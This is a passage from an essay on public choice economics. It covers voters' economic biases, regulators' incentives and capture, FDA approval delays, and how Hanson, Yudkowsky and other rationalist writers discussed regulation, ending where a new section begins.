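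Some of the public's apparent pessimism may come from how people use a three-point scale, but the antimarket and antiforeign differences are too large for that explanation. Across the 18 problems, the public's mean rating is 1.40 and the economists' is 0.75. Subtracting that 0.65 difference from each of the public's ratings would erase the gap on hard work but leave gaps of 0.45 on profits, 0.47 on jobs going overseas and 0.72 on foreign aid. The groups also disagree about which problems matter most. In Bet On It's *A Deeper Look at Economic Bias*, Caplan calculated that their ratings of the 18 problems have a correlation of only 0.30, where 1 would mean perfect agreement about relative importance.

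The answers on regulation fit the public choice account less well. The public gave "the government regulates business too much" a score of 1.22, above the economists' 1.00, though the difference was not significant once Caplan controlled for other characteristics. But the public ranked overregulation sixteenth of 18 problems, while economists ranked it among their top six. Donald Wittman, an economist who defends democracy as efficient, saw signs here of a public bias against government that might be as large as the one against markets. Caplan answered with another 1996 survey, in which 60% of Americans preferred more social spending to lower taxes. He thinks people want the programmes but dislike taxes because they overestimate waste.

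Wittman also doubted that the gaps were big enough to matter. Caplan replied that very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans differed by an average of 0.30 points per question, while the public differed by 0.52 from an imagined public of economics graduates. If so, giving everyone an economist's opinions would change American views on the economy more than converting one political extreme to the other.

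All of this treats economists as the standard of truth. An Econlib discussion of criticisms by the economist Daniel Klein raises the question of why disagreeing with economists is called bias when Caplan's own disagreements with them are not. Caplan holds that a profession's consensus is only a presumption, which anyone may try to overturn with arguments. He accepts that burden himself when he disputes most economists' assumption that voters are rational. The presumption is strong for a question like whether price controls cause shortages, but weaker for whether executives' pay is "too high", because a respondent may have fairness in mind as well as growth.

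The gap between economists and the public persisted after 1996. Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales compared the answers of a panel of prominent economists with those of a general survey of Americans on 19 questions and found an average difference of 35 percentage points in agreement, according to the Richmond Fed. The blog Offsetting Behaviour (2013) reports that they found a larger gap on questions where economists agree with one another. The gap should be smaller on those questions if people were simply siding with whichever economists they liked.

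### Ignorance or irrationality

Stephen Bennett and Jeffrey Friedman made the most thorough attack on Caplan in the symposium. They argued that he had shown only that two groups disagreed, and that he needed economic arguments to show that the public was wrong. They also rejected his explanation, on the grounds that most people have never read any economics and nobody can wilfully ignore an argument they have never heard. Friedman had already argued in Cato Unbound's *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (2006) that voters who haven't encountered economic theory "aren't irrational; they're just ignorant". Hanson expressed a similar reservation in Overcoming Bias' *Are The Big Four Econ Errors Biases?*, saying he would rather call the four biases "correlated errors" if ignorance was the main cause.

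Caplan replied that a mistake can fall somewhere between deliberate and purely accidental. A drunk driver chooses to drink and drive without choosing to crash, and heavier penalties reduce drunk driving. Similarly, voters may settle on whatever belief feels good and avoid hearing objections. He called this intellectual negligence. He added that people who knew they were ignorant could decline to have an opinion and leave the decision to the informed minority.

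His reply shows that rational irrationality is possible, but not that it explains the survey, because the 1996 interviews didn't vary how much respondents stood to lose by being wrong. Someone who has never thought about trade and someone who enjoys blaming foreigners would give the same answer over the telephone. Caplan's theory predicts that only the second would start to reason better if a mistake had serious consequences for them.

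Wittman (2005), in *Reply to Caplan*, proposed an experiment to test whether larger groups of voters make worse choices. Participants would choose among four options, the best of which takes complicated reasoning to identify. Some would receive the payoff from their own choice, and others the payoff from the majority's choice. The experimenter would then double or triple the size of the voting group. Caplan's theory implies that larger groups should do worse, because people take less care when each vote matters less. Wittman expected them to do better because individual errors would cancel out.

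Wittman had two further objections. He thought Caplan judged voters more harshly than economists judge shoppers, who spend tens of millions of dollars on worthless remedies without leading anyone to conclude that consumers are irrational. He also argued that people have little reason to correct a fact that wouldn't change their choice. In a 1995 survey, Americans on average put foreign aid at 10% of the federal budget, when it was 1%. Wittman suspected that those who overestimated it most would still want to cut it if they knew the true figure. (Guesses can't fall below zero either, so a few wild ones raise the average.)

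The comparison with shoppers is fair, but it helps democracy less than Wittman suggests, because a person who buys a useless remedy mostly wastes their own money. Caplan also argued in the *Rejoinder to Wittman* that Wittman had given up the assumption his original case depended on, that voters' errors are not systematic. Wittman's remaining standard of rationality requires only that voters respond to costs, and democracies could meet it while adopting very wasteful policies.

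### From mistaken beliefs to bad policy

Voters' errors affect policy only if people would want something different once they learned the truth, and only if governments do what voters want. On the first condition, Caplan cites a 1996 Gallup poll of about a thousand people. Interviewers asked half of them about raising the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.15 an hour, and 81% were in favour. They asked the other half whether they would favour an increase if it left fewer jobs for low-paid workers, and 40% said they would. This is strong evidence that many people's support depended on what they thought the increase would do, though the poll did not test whether it would have reduced the number of jobs.

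Immigration is a harder case because, as Wittman suggested, some voters may dislike immigrants and use economic claims as an excuse. Caplan tested this with the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, and found that beliefs about immigration's effect on growth predicted people's preferred policy far better than their general ideology did. He wrote that ideology's effect stopped being significant once he included those beliefs, but the equation in his notes shows that it was still significant. Ideology's coefficient fell by about a third, from 0.066 to 0.043, but its t-statistic was 3.16, and researchers usually count anything above about 2 as significant. Left-right ideology also doesn't measure dislike of foreigners. If hostility makes people believe that immigrants harm the economy, those beliefs will predict policy preferences well even when hostility is the real cause.

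Governments also follow public opinion only loosely. Two more contributors to the symposium, Roderick Kiewiet and Andrea Mattozzi, observed that American trade officials had put duties on carbazole violet pigment 23, which hardly any voters have heard of. Public opinion can't explain why that pigment is protected and hundreds of thousands of other products aren't. Caplan agreed, and he thinks voters determine the broad outline of policy while lobbies and officials fill in the details wherever the public is indifferent. He also accepts that democracies choose better policies than one would expect from opinion surveys.

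Almost nobody has a view on how much a power company should earn on its assets or how many trials a drug needs, so voters leave regulators a good deal of room. Officials' own motives could matter most on these questions.

### What officials want

Niskanen expected officials to seek the largest budgets they could get. *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991), the best-known collection of tests of his theory, includes a chapter by Niskanen and another on whether large budgets help officials' careers, as he assumed. *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), an appreciation of Niskanen on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, describes the results of the first two decades of tests as "mixed". The theory is hard to test partly because researchers have to make an assumption about how well the legislature supervises the agency. If a budget is smaller than Niskanen's model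 predicts, the officials may not have wanted more, or the legislature may have refused them.

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking officials directly. *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (2002) found that senior US federal executives often wanted less spending than the public did, even in areas their own departments handled. This fits poorly with Niskanen's model of bureaucrats as budget maximizers, though an executive who privately favours restraint may still request more money every year because colleagues in other agencies do.

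When interviewers ask public employees what they value in their work, many mention serving the public, which political scientists call public service motivation. These answers are hard to take at face value, since few people would tell an interviewer that they took a job for selfish reasons such as the pension. But officials also admit to self-interested motives. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, cites a study by Schofield of managers in Britain's National Health Service, who described both a sense of vocation and a wish to protect their professional reputations. One manager with nearly 20 years' service had "no intentions of falling over and making a mistake" that others could criticise.

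Schofield thought the public should be grateful for this, because people who fear criticism try harder to get things right. Clare Leaver, an economist at Oxford, suspected that the effect depends on who does the criticising.

### Regulators who avoid complaints

In American states, public utility commissions set the prices that private electricity companies may charge. If a company's costs fall, the commission can open a formal review and lower the company's prices. A review is expensive, so the commission should open one only if costs have fallen. The company knows its costs, but commissioners can only estimate them imperfectly, and some do so better than others.

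In Leaver's model, a commissioner wants to make the right decision and to appear competent to colleagues and future employers. The company threatens to publicise the mistake if the commissioner opens a review that turns out to be unjustified, but stays silent if the commissioner wrongly leaves its prices alone. Skilled commissioners don't mind this threat, because a justified review displays their skill, but less skilled ones can hide their errors by doing nothing.

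Weak commissioners can't always leave companies alone, because observers would then take every review as proof of ability, and a weak commissioner would gain by opening one. In equilibrium they sometimes follow their estimate and sometimes leave the company alone regardless. Companies therefore keep high prices too often, even though nobody has taken a bribe and every commissioner would like to serve the public. Leaver calls this "minimal squawk" behaviour, after a phrase the economist George Hilton used in 1972 for commissioners who kept companies quiet in the hope of a job with them.

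The length of a commissioner's term affects how much reputation matters. Suppose that the satisfaction of a good decision lasts for the rest of the term and the benefit of a good reputation lasts for ever afterwards. If the term has T years left and people discount the future at a rate i, the weight on reputation relative to public service is

1 ÷ [(1 + i)^(T+1) − 1].

With a discount rate of 5%, this comes to about 2.9 for five years and 1.4 for ten. Longer terms should therefore make commissioners bolder and lead to more reviews when costs are falling. A theory of capture through bribery predicts the opposite, because a company gets more from bribing a commissioner who stays longer.

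Leaver compared these predictions using 99 electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. During that period five states changed the length of their commissioners' terms, and none of the five lengthened them overall. Pennsylvania made the largest cut, from ten years to five. Reviews became rarer across the country, but they fell most where terms had become shorter:

| States | Companies facing a new review, 1982 | 1990 | Fall |
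|---|---|---|---|
| Five that changed terms (average 6.6 years to 4.8) | 63.6% | 4.6% | 59.0 points |
| 24 that kept terms of six years or more | 57.1% | 24.5% | 32.6 points |

The extra fall of 26.4 points is in the direction Leaver expected, but it is weak evidence by itself. Its standard error is 14.6 points, and a difference that large could fairly easily arise by chance among so few states. Her fuller model uses all the companies and adjusts for their costs and past reviews. In that model, moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a review by about 12 percentage points for the companies whose costs had fallen most and had no effect for those whose costs had risen most. The average effect was about 6 points. The version published in the *American Economic Review*, Leaver (2009), also rejects the capture hypothesis.

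Each additional year in regulators' terms was also associated with household electricity prices 0.0666 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. Leaver estimated the saving at about $20 per household per year, but she assumed that the average household used 105 million BTU of electricity a year, or nearly 31,000 kilowatt-hours. American homes at the time used closer to 10,000 kilowatt-hours, which would make the saving about $7.

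The state records didn't consistently show whether the company or the commission had asked for a review, so Leaver counted both kinds. The results are most informative for years when costs were falling, because a company then has little reason to request a price change. A larger limitation is that she tested only one kind of capture, in which companies buy commissioners. Her evidence is against that kind, but it doesn't show whether companies intimidate commissioners. Commissioners who keep quiet because they fear a company's press releases still favour the company, and its customers still pay too much.

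Governments often respond to corruption scandals by shortening regulators' terms. If Leaver is right, this reform makes honest but nervous regulators more timid.

### Regulators with an eye on their next job

Officials who expect to work for the industry they regulate might go easy on it, but they could also impress employers by showing they understand the rules and can enforce them. Researchers have found both patterns. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, had generally pursued tougher enforcement if they later left for private law firms, although it also found some signs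 of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

The nature of the work may explain the difference. An examiner decides thousands of applications that almost nobody else reads, and can favour a firm without harming their reputation. A lawyer's loss in a fraud case is public, and law firms that defend clients against the agency want to hire people who win. But none of this proves that the prospect of a job caused the behaviour. Firms may hire the officials they got on with, and an examiner who admired a firm's inventions might approve its patents and also want to work there.

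Simple counts of job moves by banking regulators can be misleading. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more regulators left for private employers when enforcement was more intense. If banks were mainly rewarding lenient supervisors, departures should have been more common when enforcement was light. The finding fits better with banks needing people who understand the complicated rules they face.

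### What it takes to prove capture

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and David Moss, a historian of economic policy, thought scholars had been calling agencies captured on far too little evidence. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) they proposed a stricter standard. A researcher should say what policy would serve the public, defend that account, and show that actual policy shifted away from it towards what the industry wanted. The researcher must also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it.

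Few studies meet the whole standard. Leaver clearly defines the public interest (opening a review when costs have fallen enough to justify it) and has evidence that policy departs from it in the companies' favour, but she has no record of a company making a threat. The patent study found a suspicious pattern of decisions but can't easily show what the firms intended. Stigler's argument that industries generally acquire their regulators would need this kind of evidence for many industries.

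Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Capture is strong if the industry's influence makes the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, and weak if the rules still do some good, but less than they should. Proof of weak capture is a reason to reform an agency but not to abolish it, a distinction that public choice arguments often omit.

Carpenter's own research concerns the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he describes how the agency's authority depends on its reputation for protecting patients, which it guards among audiences such as scientists, doctors, Congress and drug companies. An approval is hard to reverse without embarrassment, so officials gain by waiting for more information, but they also lose standing when patients die waiting. In earlier work, Carpenter found that the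 agency acted faster on drugs for diseases with richer patient organisations and more press coverage.

This is a kind of self-interest, and like blame asymmetry, it makes caution attractive. But it doesn't make the agency equally slow with every drug, because well-organised patients can punish it for delay. Drugs for neglected diseases may wait longer for no medical reason, because the people who need them can't apply that pressure.

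Carpenter also showed that favourable treatment of large firms can arise without capture. *Protection without Capture* (2004) models a regulator that learns about products and companies over time. It approves familiar companies faster because it is less uncertain about them. The delays newcomers face look like protection for established firms, even if those firms never lobby. This makes the last section's way of telling a captured regulator from a fearful one, by whether it is hard on newcomers, less reliable than it seems. A researcher would need to check whether established firms keep their advantage when the regulator knows the newcomer equally well.

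### Officials who are mistaken

Public choice economists usually assume that officials understand their situation and pursue their interests sensibly. Researchers in behavioural public choice drop that assumption. If consumers misjudge risks and give too much weight to vivid stories, officials probably do too, and they may have less reason to correct themselves because other people suffer the consequences.

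Hirshleifer (2007), in *Psychological Bias as a Driver of Financial Regulation*, applies this to rules for investors. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, many employees lost retirement savings they had invested in its shares. Their story helped create the public anger behind the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which imposed new reporting rules on companies. Hirshleifer points out that disclosure rules did little about the employees' actual mistake, keeping so much of their savings in one company. Acting against scoundrels was more popular than telling victims to diversify, which felt unjust.

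Hirshleifer also discusses omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than equal harm from failing to act. Experimental subjects have advised against vaccinating a child even when the vaccine was much less likely to kill than the disease. Before 1974, American rules for pension funds required each investment to be prudent by itself, which discouraged managers from buying assets that look risky alone but make a whole portfolio safer. Hirshleifer offers these cases as illustrations and doesn't weigh them against other explanations, such as lobbying by firms that gained from the rules.

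*Overriding Consumer Preferences with Energy Regulations* (2013), by Ted Gayer and W. Kip Viscusi, examines how American agencies justified efficiency rules for cars and appliances. The agencies claimed larger benefits for the buyers themselves, through lower running costs, than for the environment. Those benefits count only if buyers had been overlooking savings that were in their own interest. Gayer and Viscusi objected that the agencies assumed such mistakes without good evidence and ignored the possibility that people preferred a more powerful car or a cheaper fridge. Officials whose mission is to save energy may naturally assume that everyone else undervalues it. An agency that wanted to expand its powers would also benefit from the same calculation, so the study cannot show which motive was at work.

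Viscusi came closer to doing so in an earlier study with James Hamilton, *Are Risk Regulators Rational?* (1999), on the clean-up of hazardous waste sites in the United States. They found that officials' decisions reflected both common errors in judging risk and political pressure from the areas around the sites, and that removing either influence would have left the other.

The two causes can also reinforce each other. James Cooper and William Kovacic, who had both worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, modelled this in *Behavioral Economics: Implications for Regulatory Behavior* (2012). In their model, a regulator weighs what is best in the long run against what pleases its political overseers now. Short-sightedness and several other common biases push it towards what the overseers want. The result is theoretical, and Cooper and Kovacic didn't measure how biased actual regulators are.

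The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Public choice economists usually recommend changing incentives. Rewarding officials for good decisions should work if they know which ones are good. If they sincerely misjudge risks, they also need better information and someone outside the agency to check their reasoning.

### When regulators act for themselves

There is good evidence that self-interest, in the form of concern for reputation and career, affects regulators' decisions, but much weaker evidence that regulators mainly seek larger budgets or sell their decisions to industry. The commissioners Leaver studied and the drug officials Carpenter studied appear to want to do their jobs well, yet they still depart from the public interest in predictable ways.

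Whether regulators are too lenient or too cautious depends largely on who can expose their mistakes. A power company can publicise an unjustified review, but its customers don't know when the commission fails to hold a justified one, so the commission is too lenient. The FDA is blamed more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one, which pushes it towards caution except where organised patients complain about delay. Officials are most tempted to favour a firm when they make many decisions that outsiders never see, as patent examiners do.

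Most of this research concerns American agencies that set prices or approve products one at a time, and much of the data is decades old. It is more useful for predicting how a particular regulator will err than for supporting a general presumption that regulation does more harm than good. Such a prediction requires knowing who benefits, who notices the failures, and whether anyone outside the agency checks the cases in which it did nothing.

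## What Overcoming Bias and LessWrong said about government

Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote about drugs, banks and elections, but rarely about public choice as a theory. Their explanations of what went wrong often differed from those of Hanson's colleagues at George Mason. These details help trace influence. If Yudkowsky repeats an economist's argument in a post, he must have known it, but the economist may have done little to change his views if he had believed the conclusion since childhood.

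### Shops for banned products

Readers of the blogs kept returning to one of Hanson's proposals. *The "Would Have Banned" Label* (Hanson 1996) suggested a law, perhaps a constitutional amendment, to stop regulators from banning products that do no substantial harm to third parties. Regulators could instead mark these products with a skull and crossbones, a dead cat or the word "BAD". Hanson reasoned that if regulators are competent and honest, consumers learn as much from the label as they would from a ban. If regulators aren't, consumers can ignore the label, and the only loss is the money spent on it. He also wondered why voters too irrational to heed a label would support bans by the people who wrote it.

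Hanson brought the idea of shops for products that regulators disapprove of to Overcoming Bias in early March 2007. He wrote *Paternalism Is About Bias* ahead of a public debate with David Balan, another contributor. The shops would sell only to customers who had passed a test showing they understood that regulators disapproved. Hanson thought governments forbid such shops because people would use them. He argued that citizens don't always believe regulators, that regulators think citizens are wrong to ignore them, and that both sides probably underestimate their own bias. Unless someone can show that regulators are less biased, he wrote, paternalism is "just arrogance". By the same reasoning, a defender of regulation could ask Hanson to show that citizens are less biased.

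The blog also published the opposite view. The post *Paternal policies fight cognitive bias, slash information costs, and privelege responsible subselves* lists errors gamblers make, such as the gambler's fallacy and overconfidence, and treats outside scrutiny as a way to correct them.

Hanson also made a more technical argument in the paper that won him his job at George Mason in 1999. He explained it years later in *A Model of Paternalism*. In the model, a regulator knows how good a product is and consumers don't, but the regulator wants them to use slightly more or less of it than they would choose. Consumers know this, so they don't fully believe what the regulator tells them.

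An invented example shows how this can lead to bans. Suppose a medicine's quality q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An informed consumer would use an amount equal to q, and the regulator would prefer q + 0.1. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the amount used and the amount they prefer. If consumers knew q, the regulator would gain nothing from a ban. But suppose they know only whether a medicine is on sale. The regulator will then ban every medicine with a quality below 0.2. The rest have an average quality of 0.6, so consumers use 0.6 of each. For a medicine at exactly 0.2, the regulator's preferred amount is 0.3, halfway between 0.6 and nothing, so it doesn't mind whether the medicine is on sale.

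Consumers and the regulator would both do better with a crude label. If the regulator calls medicines below 0.3 "poor" and the rest "good", consumers will use 0.15 of a poor medicine and 0.65 of a good one. They can believe the label because at 0.3 the regulator's preferred amount is 0.4, halfway between 0.15 and 0.65. The average loss falls from about 0.045 to 0.031 for consumers and from about 0.059 to 0.041 for the regulator.

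Hanson proved that the regulator and consumers are both better off on average without bans if the regulator wants people to use more of a product than they would choose. Regulators may want this for medicines. His theorem doesn't cover bans on products the regulator wants people to use less, such as alcohol. The model also weakens his 1996 claim that a label conveys as much as a ban, since it explains why consumers might not believe the label.

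Hanson's opposition to bans therefore predates his arrival at George Mason, and his formal argument does not depend on selfish officials, captured agencies or foolish voters. Readers who learned the argument from him were not learning Buchanan's public choice.

Within days, Yudkowsky (2007) replied in *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided*, listing three "excellent arguments" for the shops: individual liberty, "the career incentive of bureaucrats to prohibit everything", and legislators being as biased as everyone else. The second and third are standard public choice arguments. But he also insisted that some poor mother of five would buy "Dr. Snakeoil's Sulfuric Acid Drink" for her arthritis and die. When readers took this as an argument for regulation, he objected that it was only a prediction. He thought supporters of the shops should admit that she would die without deserving it,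 and then argue that the benefits were greater. He told one reader who thought he favoured regulation in this case that he neither favoured nor really opposed it.

Some readers thought the example left out the main reason for banning products, which is harm to people other than the buyer. Someone who buys useless brake pads, for instance, may run over a pedestrian. Hanson had exempted such products in 1996 but left the exemption out of his 2007 post. Other readers doubted that anyone would sell the acid drink. The essay is good evidence that Yudkowsky knew and accepted the argument about bureaucrats' careers, but he did not conclude that the shops should open.

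### Banks, regulators and voters

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress considered creating an agency to protect borrowers and bank customers. Hanson objected that ignorant customers could choose a bank by whatever method ignorant voters could use to decide whom to trust on bank regulation. Customers also have much more reason to choose carefully, since they bear the full loss from picking a bad bank, while a single vote hardly ever decides who appoints the regulator. *Political Ignorance and the Case Against Paternalistic Regulation*, a post on the law professors' blog Volokh Conspiracy, makes the same comparison, so readers could also find the argument outside Hanson's writing.

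Many of Hanson's commenters replied that voters don't choose regulators. They elect legislators, who delegate to an agency and have their own reputations to consider when they approve its leaders. Others pointed out that banks employ analysts to design products that customers will misunderstand. Hanson's argument also ignores economies of scale. An agency can study a confusing mortgage contract once and publish the result, whereas ten million borrowers would each have to spend an hour on it. The agency's staff can therefore know far more than the voters who indirectly appointed them. A private adviser could do the same work, as another commenter noted, though customers would still have to decide which adviser to trust.

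Hanson answered that people who want independent regulators for banks and medicines wouldn't want other authorities to be as independent. He doubted they would accept police who decide guilt with little oversight from juries, a church with power to punish sinners, or a military that picks its own wars. He suggested that modern societies are proud of having escaped those older authorities, and that people feel less threatened by regulators who lower the status of business. Commenters replied that independent courts are a foundation of Western justice and that safety agencies are accountable to somebody. His comparison shows that people are selective about independence, but he gave no evidence that status is the reason.

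The studies of regulators in the previous section would have supported both sides. Electricity commissioners were partly independent of voters, as Hanson's critics said, but they avoided decisions that the companies would complain about.

In *Regulatory Bias*, Hanson wrote about what governments choose to regulate. Someone who cooks a holiday meal for twenty people has few rules to follow, while the owner of a tiny diner serving ten has a huge rule book. Hanson listed seven such preferences. He thought rules tend to be stricter for firms than for individuals, for paid exchanges than for unpaid ones, and for synthetic chemicals than for natural ones. He thought they also tend to be stricter for new ways of doing things than for familiar ones, for machines in control than for people, for foreigners than for locals, and for businesses than for non-profits.

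He wrote that clever people can justify each of these preferences, but few others could quickly think of the justifications, so those are probably not why most people hold the preferences. One commenter replied that the law does cover home cooks, since a guest who gets food poisoning can sue. Another thought that people find it hard to put their reasons into words, and that rules help customers trust a restaurant they have never visited. The second reply is persuasive because people can follow a sensible custom without being able to explain it.

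Caplan reposted the list in *Hanson on Regulatory Bias* and noticed that it closely overlapped with his own antimarket, antiforeign and make-work biases, though he didn't think Hanson had this in mind. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Caplan thanks Hanson for years of debate over lunch. If even Caplan couldn't tell whether Hanson was borrowing from him, similar wording is weak evidence of what a distant reader of the blog took from either of them.

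Hanson's own explanations of excessive regulation often had little to do with self-interest. He once suggested that voters and regulators overestimate how well they can foresee problems, and want to be seen doing something whenever one occurs. If so, he thought, governments would over-regulate themselves too, which would explain complaints about the rules on American teachers and police officers. *Why Excess Regulation?* (Hanson, June 2026) starts from how quickly competing systems such as firms, nations and cultures can adapt.

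Yudkowsky wrote about elections in early January 2008. In "The Two-Party Swindle" he compared party supporters to sports fans, who cheer for one team and forget that the players on both sides have more in common with each other than with the crowd. In "Stop Voting for Nincompoops" he attacked the advice to vote for the lesser evil to avoid wasting a vote, because if everyone follows it, bad candidates keep winning even when most voters would prefer somebody else. The voters he describes are stuck with politicians they don't want, whereas Caplan thinks voters get the bad policies they ask for. Yudkowsky also urged his readers to vote differently, which suggests his main point was not that a single vote almost never matters.

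### The silent deaths of regulation

Hanson asked on the blog why Americans should wait for drugs that other countries have already approved. Tabarrok similarly proposes letting American companies sell any drug approved in places such as Canada, Australia or the European Union. One of Hanson's commenters objected that companies would then seek approval from whichever agency was least able to examine their drugs. Another brought up thalidomide, a sedative that caused about 10,000 birth defects worldwide but only 17 in the United States, where the FDA had not approved it.

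In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) replied to the thalidomide example by arguing that people give too little weight to "the many silent deaths of regulation" and too much to the few visible deaths that regulation could have prevented. According to a source he linked to, the FDA's slow approvals prevent 5,000 casualties a year and cause at least 20,000 to 120,000.

These figures are probably ten times too high. Gieringer (1985) estimated in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* that delay led to 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade, and Yudkowsky gives almost exactly the same range per year. He or his source seems to have mistaken decades for years. If the figure of 5,000 casualties prevented contains the same error, his ratio still holds.

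Gieringer, a policy consultant writing in the Cato Institute's journal, estimated that new drugs had lowered annual American deaths by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people between 1950 and 1977, an improvement of about 1.9 to 3.8 each year. In a population of some 200 million, delaying this progress by one year would cause about 3,700 to 7,600 extra deaths a year, or 37,000 to 76,000 a decade. He then adjusted the result for approval times of 8 to 19 months, leaving out tuberculosis drugs at the low end. He warned that it might be an overestimate, because doctors had neglected blood-pressure drugs for years after they became available. The calculation also counts the whole review as wasted time, although any system that checks drugs before sale would need some of it.

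Gieringer thought the FDA had been lucky with thalidomide. More laboratory studies might well have missed the danger, as 13 of 22 later animal experiments did. But news of the birth defects arrived from Europe while the American application was still pending, and Gieringer estimated that approval might have caused another 10,000 to 19,000 casualties. His best example of harm from delay is timolol, a heart drug that could prevent 6,500 to 10,000 deaths a year. The FDA took seven months to approve it for preventing second heart attacks after a study showed that it worked, and he estimated that 4,000 to 5,800 people died as a result. Doctors could legally have prescribed a similar drug in the meantime, but few liked to do so for an unapproved use.

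Tabarrok and the economist Daniel Klein argue in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, on their website about the agency, that officials delay drugs because they are blamed more for approving a harmful one than for holding up a good one. They acknowledge that officials have faced pressure over delays when patients were well organised, especially during the AIDS epidemic.

Thousands of people were dying of COVID-19 every week while the FDA reviewed vaccines. In 2021 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the rationalist community's most popular writers, attacked the agency's record. The economist Cochrane (2021) blamed bad incentives for that record and praised Alexander's ideas for reform, especially ending the rule that insurers must pay for whatever the FDA approves. Some critics said the delay had killed 100,000 Americans. A reporter who had written a book on the vaccine race disputes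 this in an article excerpted in Hot Air's *How many Americans died because the FDA delayed the COVID vaccines* (2022). The figure assumes that vaccination could have started by the end of October 2020, six to eight weeks earlier than it did. The reporter thought the review could have been at most about a week shorter, as it was in Britain, and nobody knows how many doses Pfizer would have had ready in October. In a discussion at Econlib's *Scott Alexander on the FDA*, a reader defended the agency's caution, arguing that most experimental drugs don't work and many are dangerous. Even a week's delay could have led to many deaths, but the larger estimates depend on a timetable that probably wasn't possible.

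### A warning about political arguments

Yudkowsky published *Politics is the Mind-Killer* on 18 February 2007, two weeks before his reply to Hanson. He argued that people evolved in small groups where losing a political argument could be fatal, so they treat arguments as soldiers and feel that criticising their own side is treason. He therefore advised writers who want to teach clear thinking to avoid examples from current politics. His example was an AI textbook puzzle about whether Nixon was a pacifist, given that Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Readers who like or dislike Nixon will think about him instead of the logic. For points that are about politics, Yudkowsky recommended using Louis XVI as the example.

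Yudkowsky gave no opinion in the essay on whether governments work well. He called politics "an important domain to which we should individually apply our rationality" and said he wasn't asking anyone to be apolitical. But he thought it was a terrible subject for beginners to practise on, and he asked people who did discuss it to avoid gratuitous attacks on a whole party. He kept writing about government himself.

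Readers came to treat this advice as a stricter rule. Yudkowsky linked to the essay from LessWrong's introductory page in February 2009, so newcomers could read it before anything else. The LessWrong wiki's summary, reproduced in a 2011 rerun of the essay, includes the words "If you must talk about politics", which make discussing the subject sound like a lapse. A year later someone posted a reply titled "'Politics is the mind-killer' is the mind-killer". In 2019 another member wrote that the slogan had put him off political subjects for years, until he reread the essay and noticed that it said people *can* turn into "slogan-chanting zombies", not that they must. One commenter found the rule absurd on a site whose members discussed what a superintelligent AI should do with the world, since any plan for combining everyone's values needs something like a vote.

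This norm could have discouraged policy work even among people who trusted governments. It could also have preserved the opinions members already held, because people seldom revise a belief that nobody around them questions. But a member could easily follow a rule about what to discuss on a website and still brief a minister.

### From regulators to civilizations

Yudkowsky's most general account of institutional failure is his short book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which MIRI published in 2017. His term "civilizational inadequacy" means the failure of whole societies to do obviously beneficial things because of their incentives. The book's main idea comes from a contrast with the stock market. If a share is too cheap, anyone who notices can profit by buying it, which corrects the price. But if a central bank has the wrong policy, an outsider who notices can't make money by fixing it, so the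 mistake can last for years. Yudkowsky believed this had happened at the Bank of Japan. He had learned from economics bloggers that it was creating too little money, and he thought its governors had little to gain personally from changing course.

He distinguished three causes of such failures. Decision-makers may gain nothing from helping the people affected. They may be unable to get reliable information that someone else has. Or everyone may be stuck in a bad arrangement that no one can improve by acting alone, as when scientists publish in a prestigious but expensive journal because other scientists do. The first cause is close to public choice, and the third is the problem Olson described. But Yudkowsky applied all three to universities, hospitals and charities as well as governments. A reader convinced by the book would expect regulators to fail, but would have less reason to expect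 private institutions to do better.

One of Yudkowsky's main examples concerns infants who can't digest food and have to be fed through a vein. The standard American formula contained soybean oil and damaged some of their livers, while a fish-oil product called Omegaven was available in Europe. Rationalists often cite the case against the FDA, which didn't approve Omegaven for these infants until 2018. But the history supports Yudkowsky's claim that many institutions failed at once more than it supports the common version, in which a regulator blocked a cure. In the early 2000s, the pharmacist Kathleen Gura, who promoted the treatment in Boston, couldn't convince colleagues of her results in mice, get funding, or interest the manufacturer in sponsoring research. In 2005 the FDA itself suggested that she apply for permission to study the treatment, and then granted it.

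Alexander had defended government in the early 2010s in his *Non-Libertarian FAQ*. He imagined a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the pollution wipes out all their profit. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If all the farms use one, each makes $700. But an owner who switches his filter off makes $999, while the others make $699, and if everyone does the same, they all make nothing. A law requiring filters would make every owner better off.

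This is also Olson's logic, which public choice economists use to explain why consumers don't organise against a tariff. Alexander used it to explain why people sometimes need a government to make them cooperate. Elsewhere in the FAQ he argued that markets fail badly when buyers lack information, and he defended the competence of government with examples of programmes he considered successes. When he reposted the FAQ in 2017, he wrote that it no longer fully reflected his views. But his later attack on the FDA doesn't have to contradict it. Someone could consistently want both the filter law and the freedom to buy an unproven drug, because a polluter harms his neighbours while a patient who takes the drug mostly risks his own health.

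### Beliefs from before the blog

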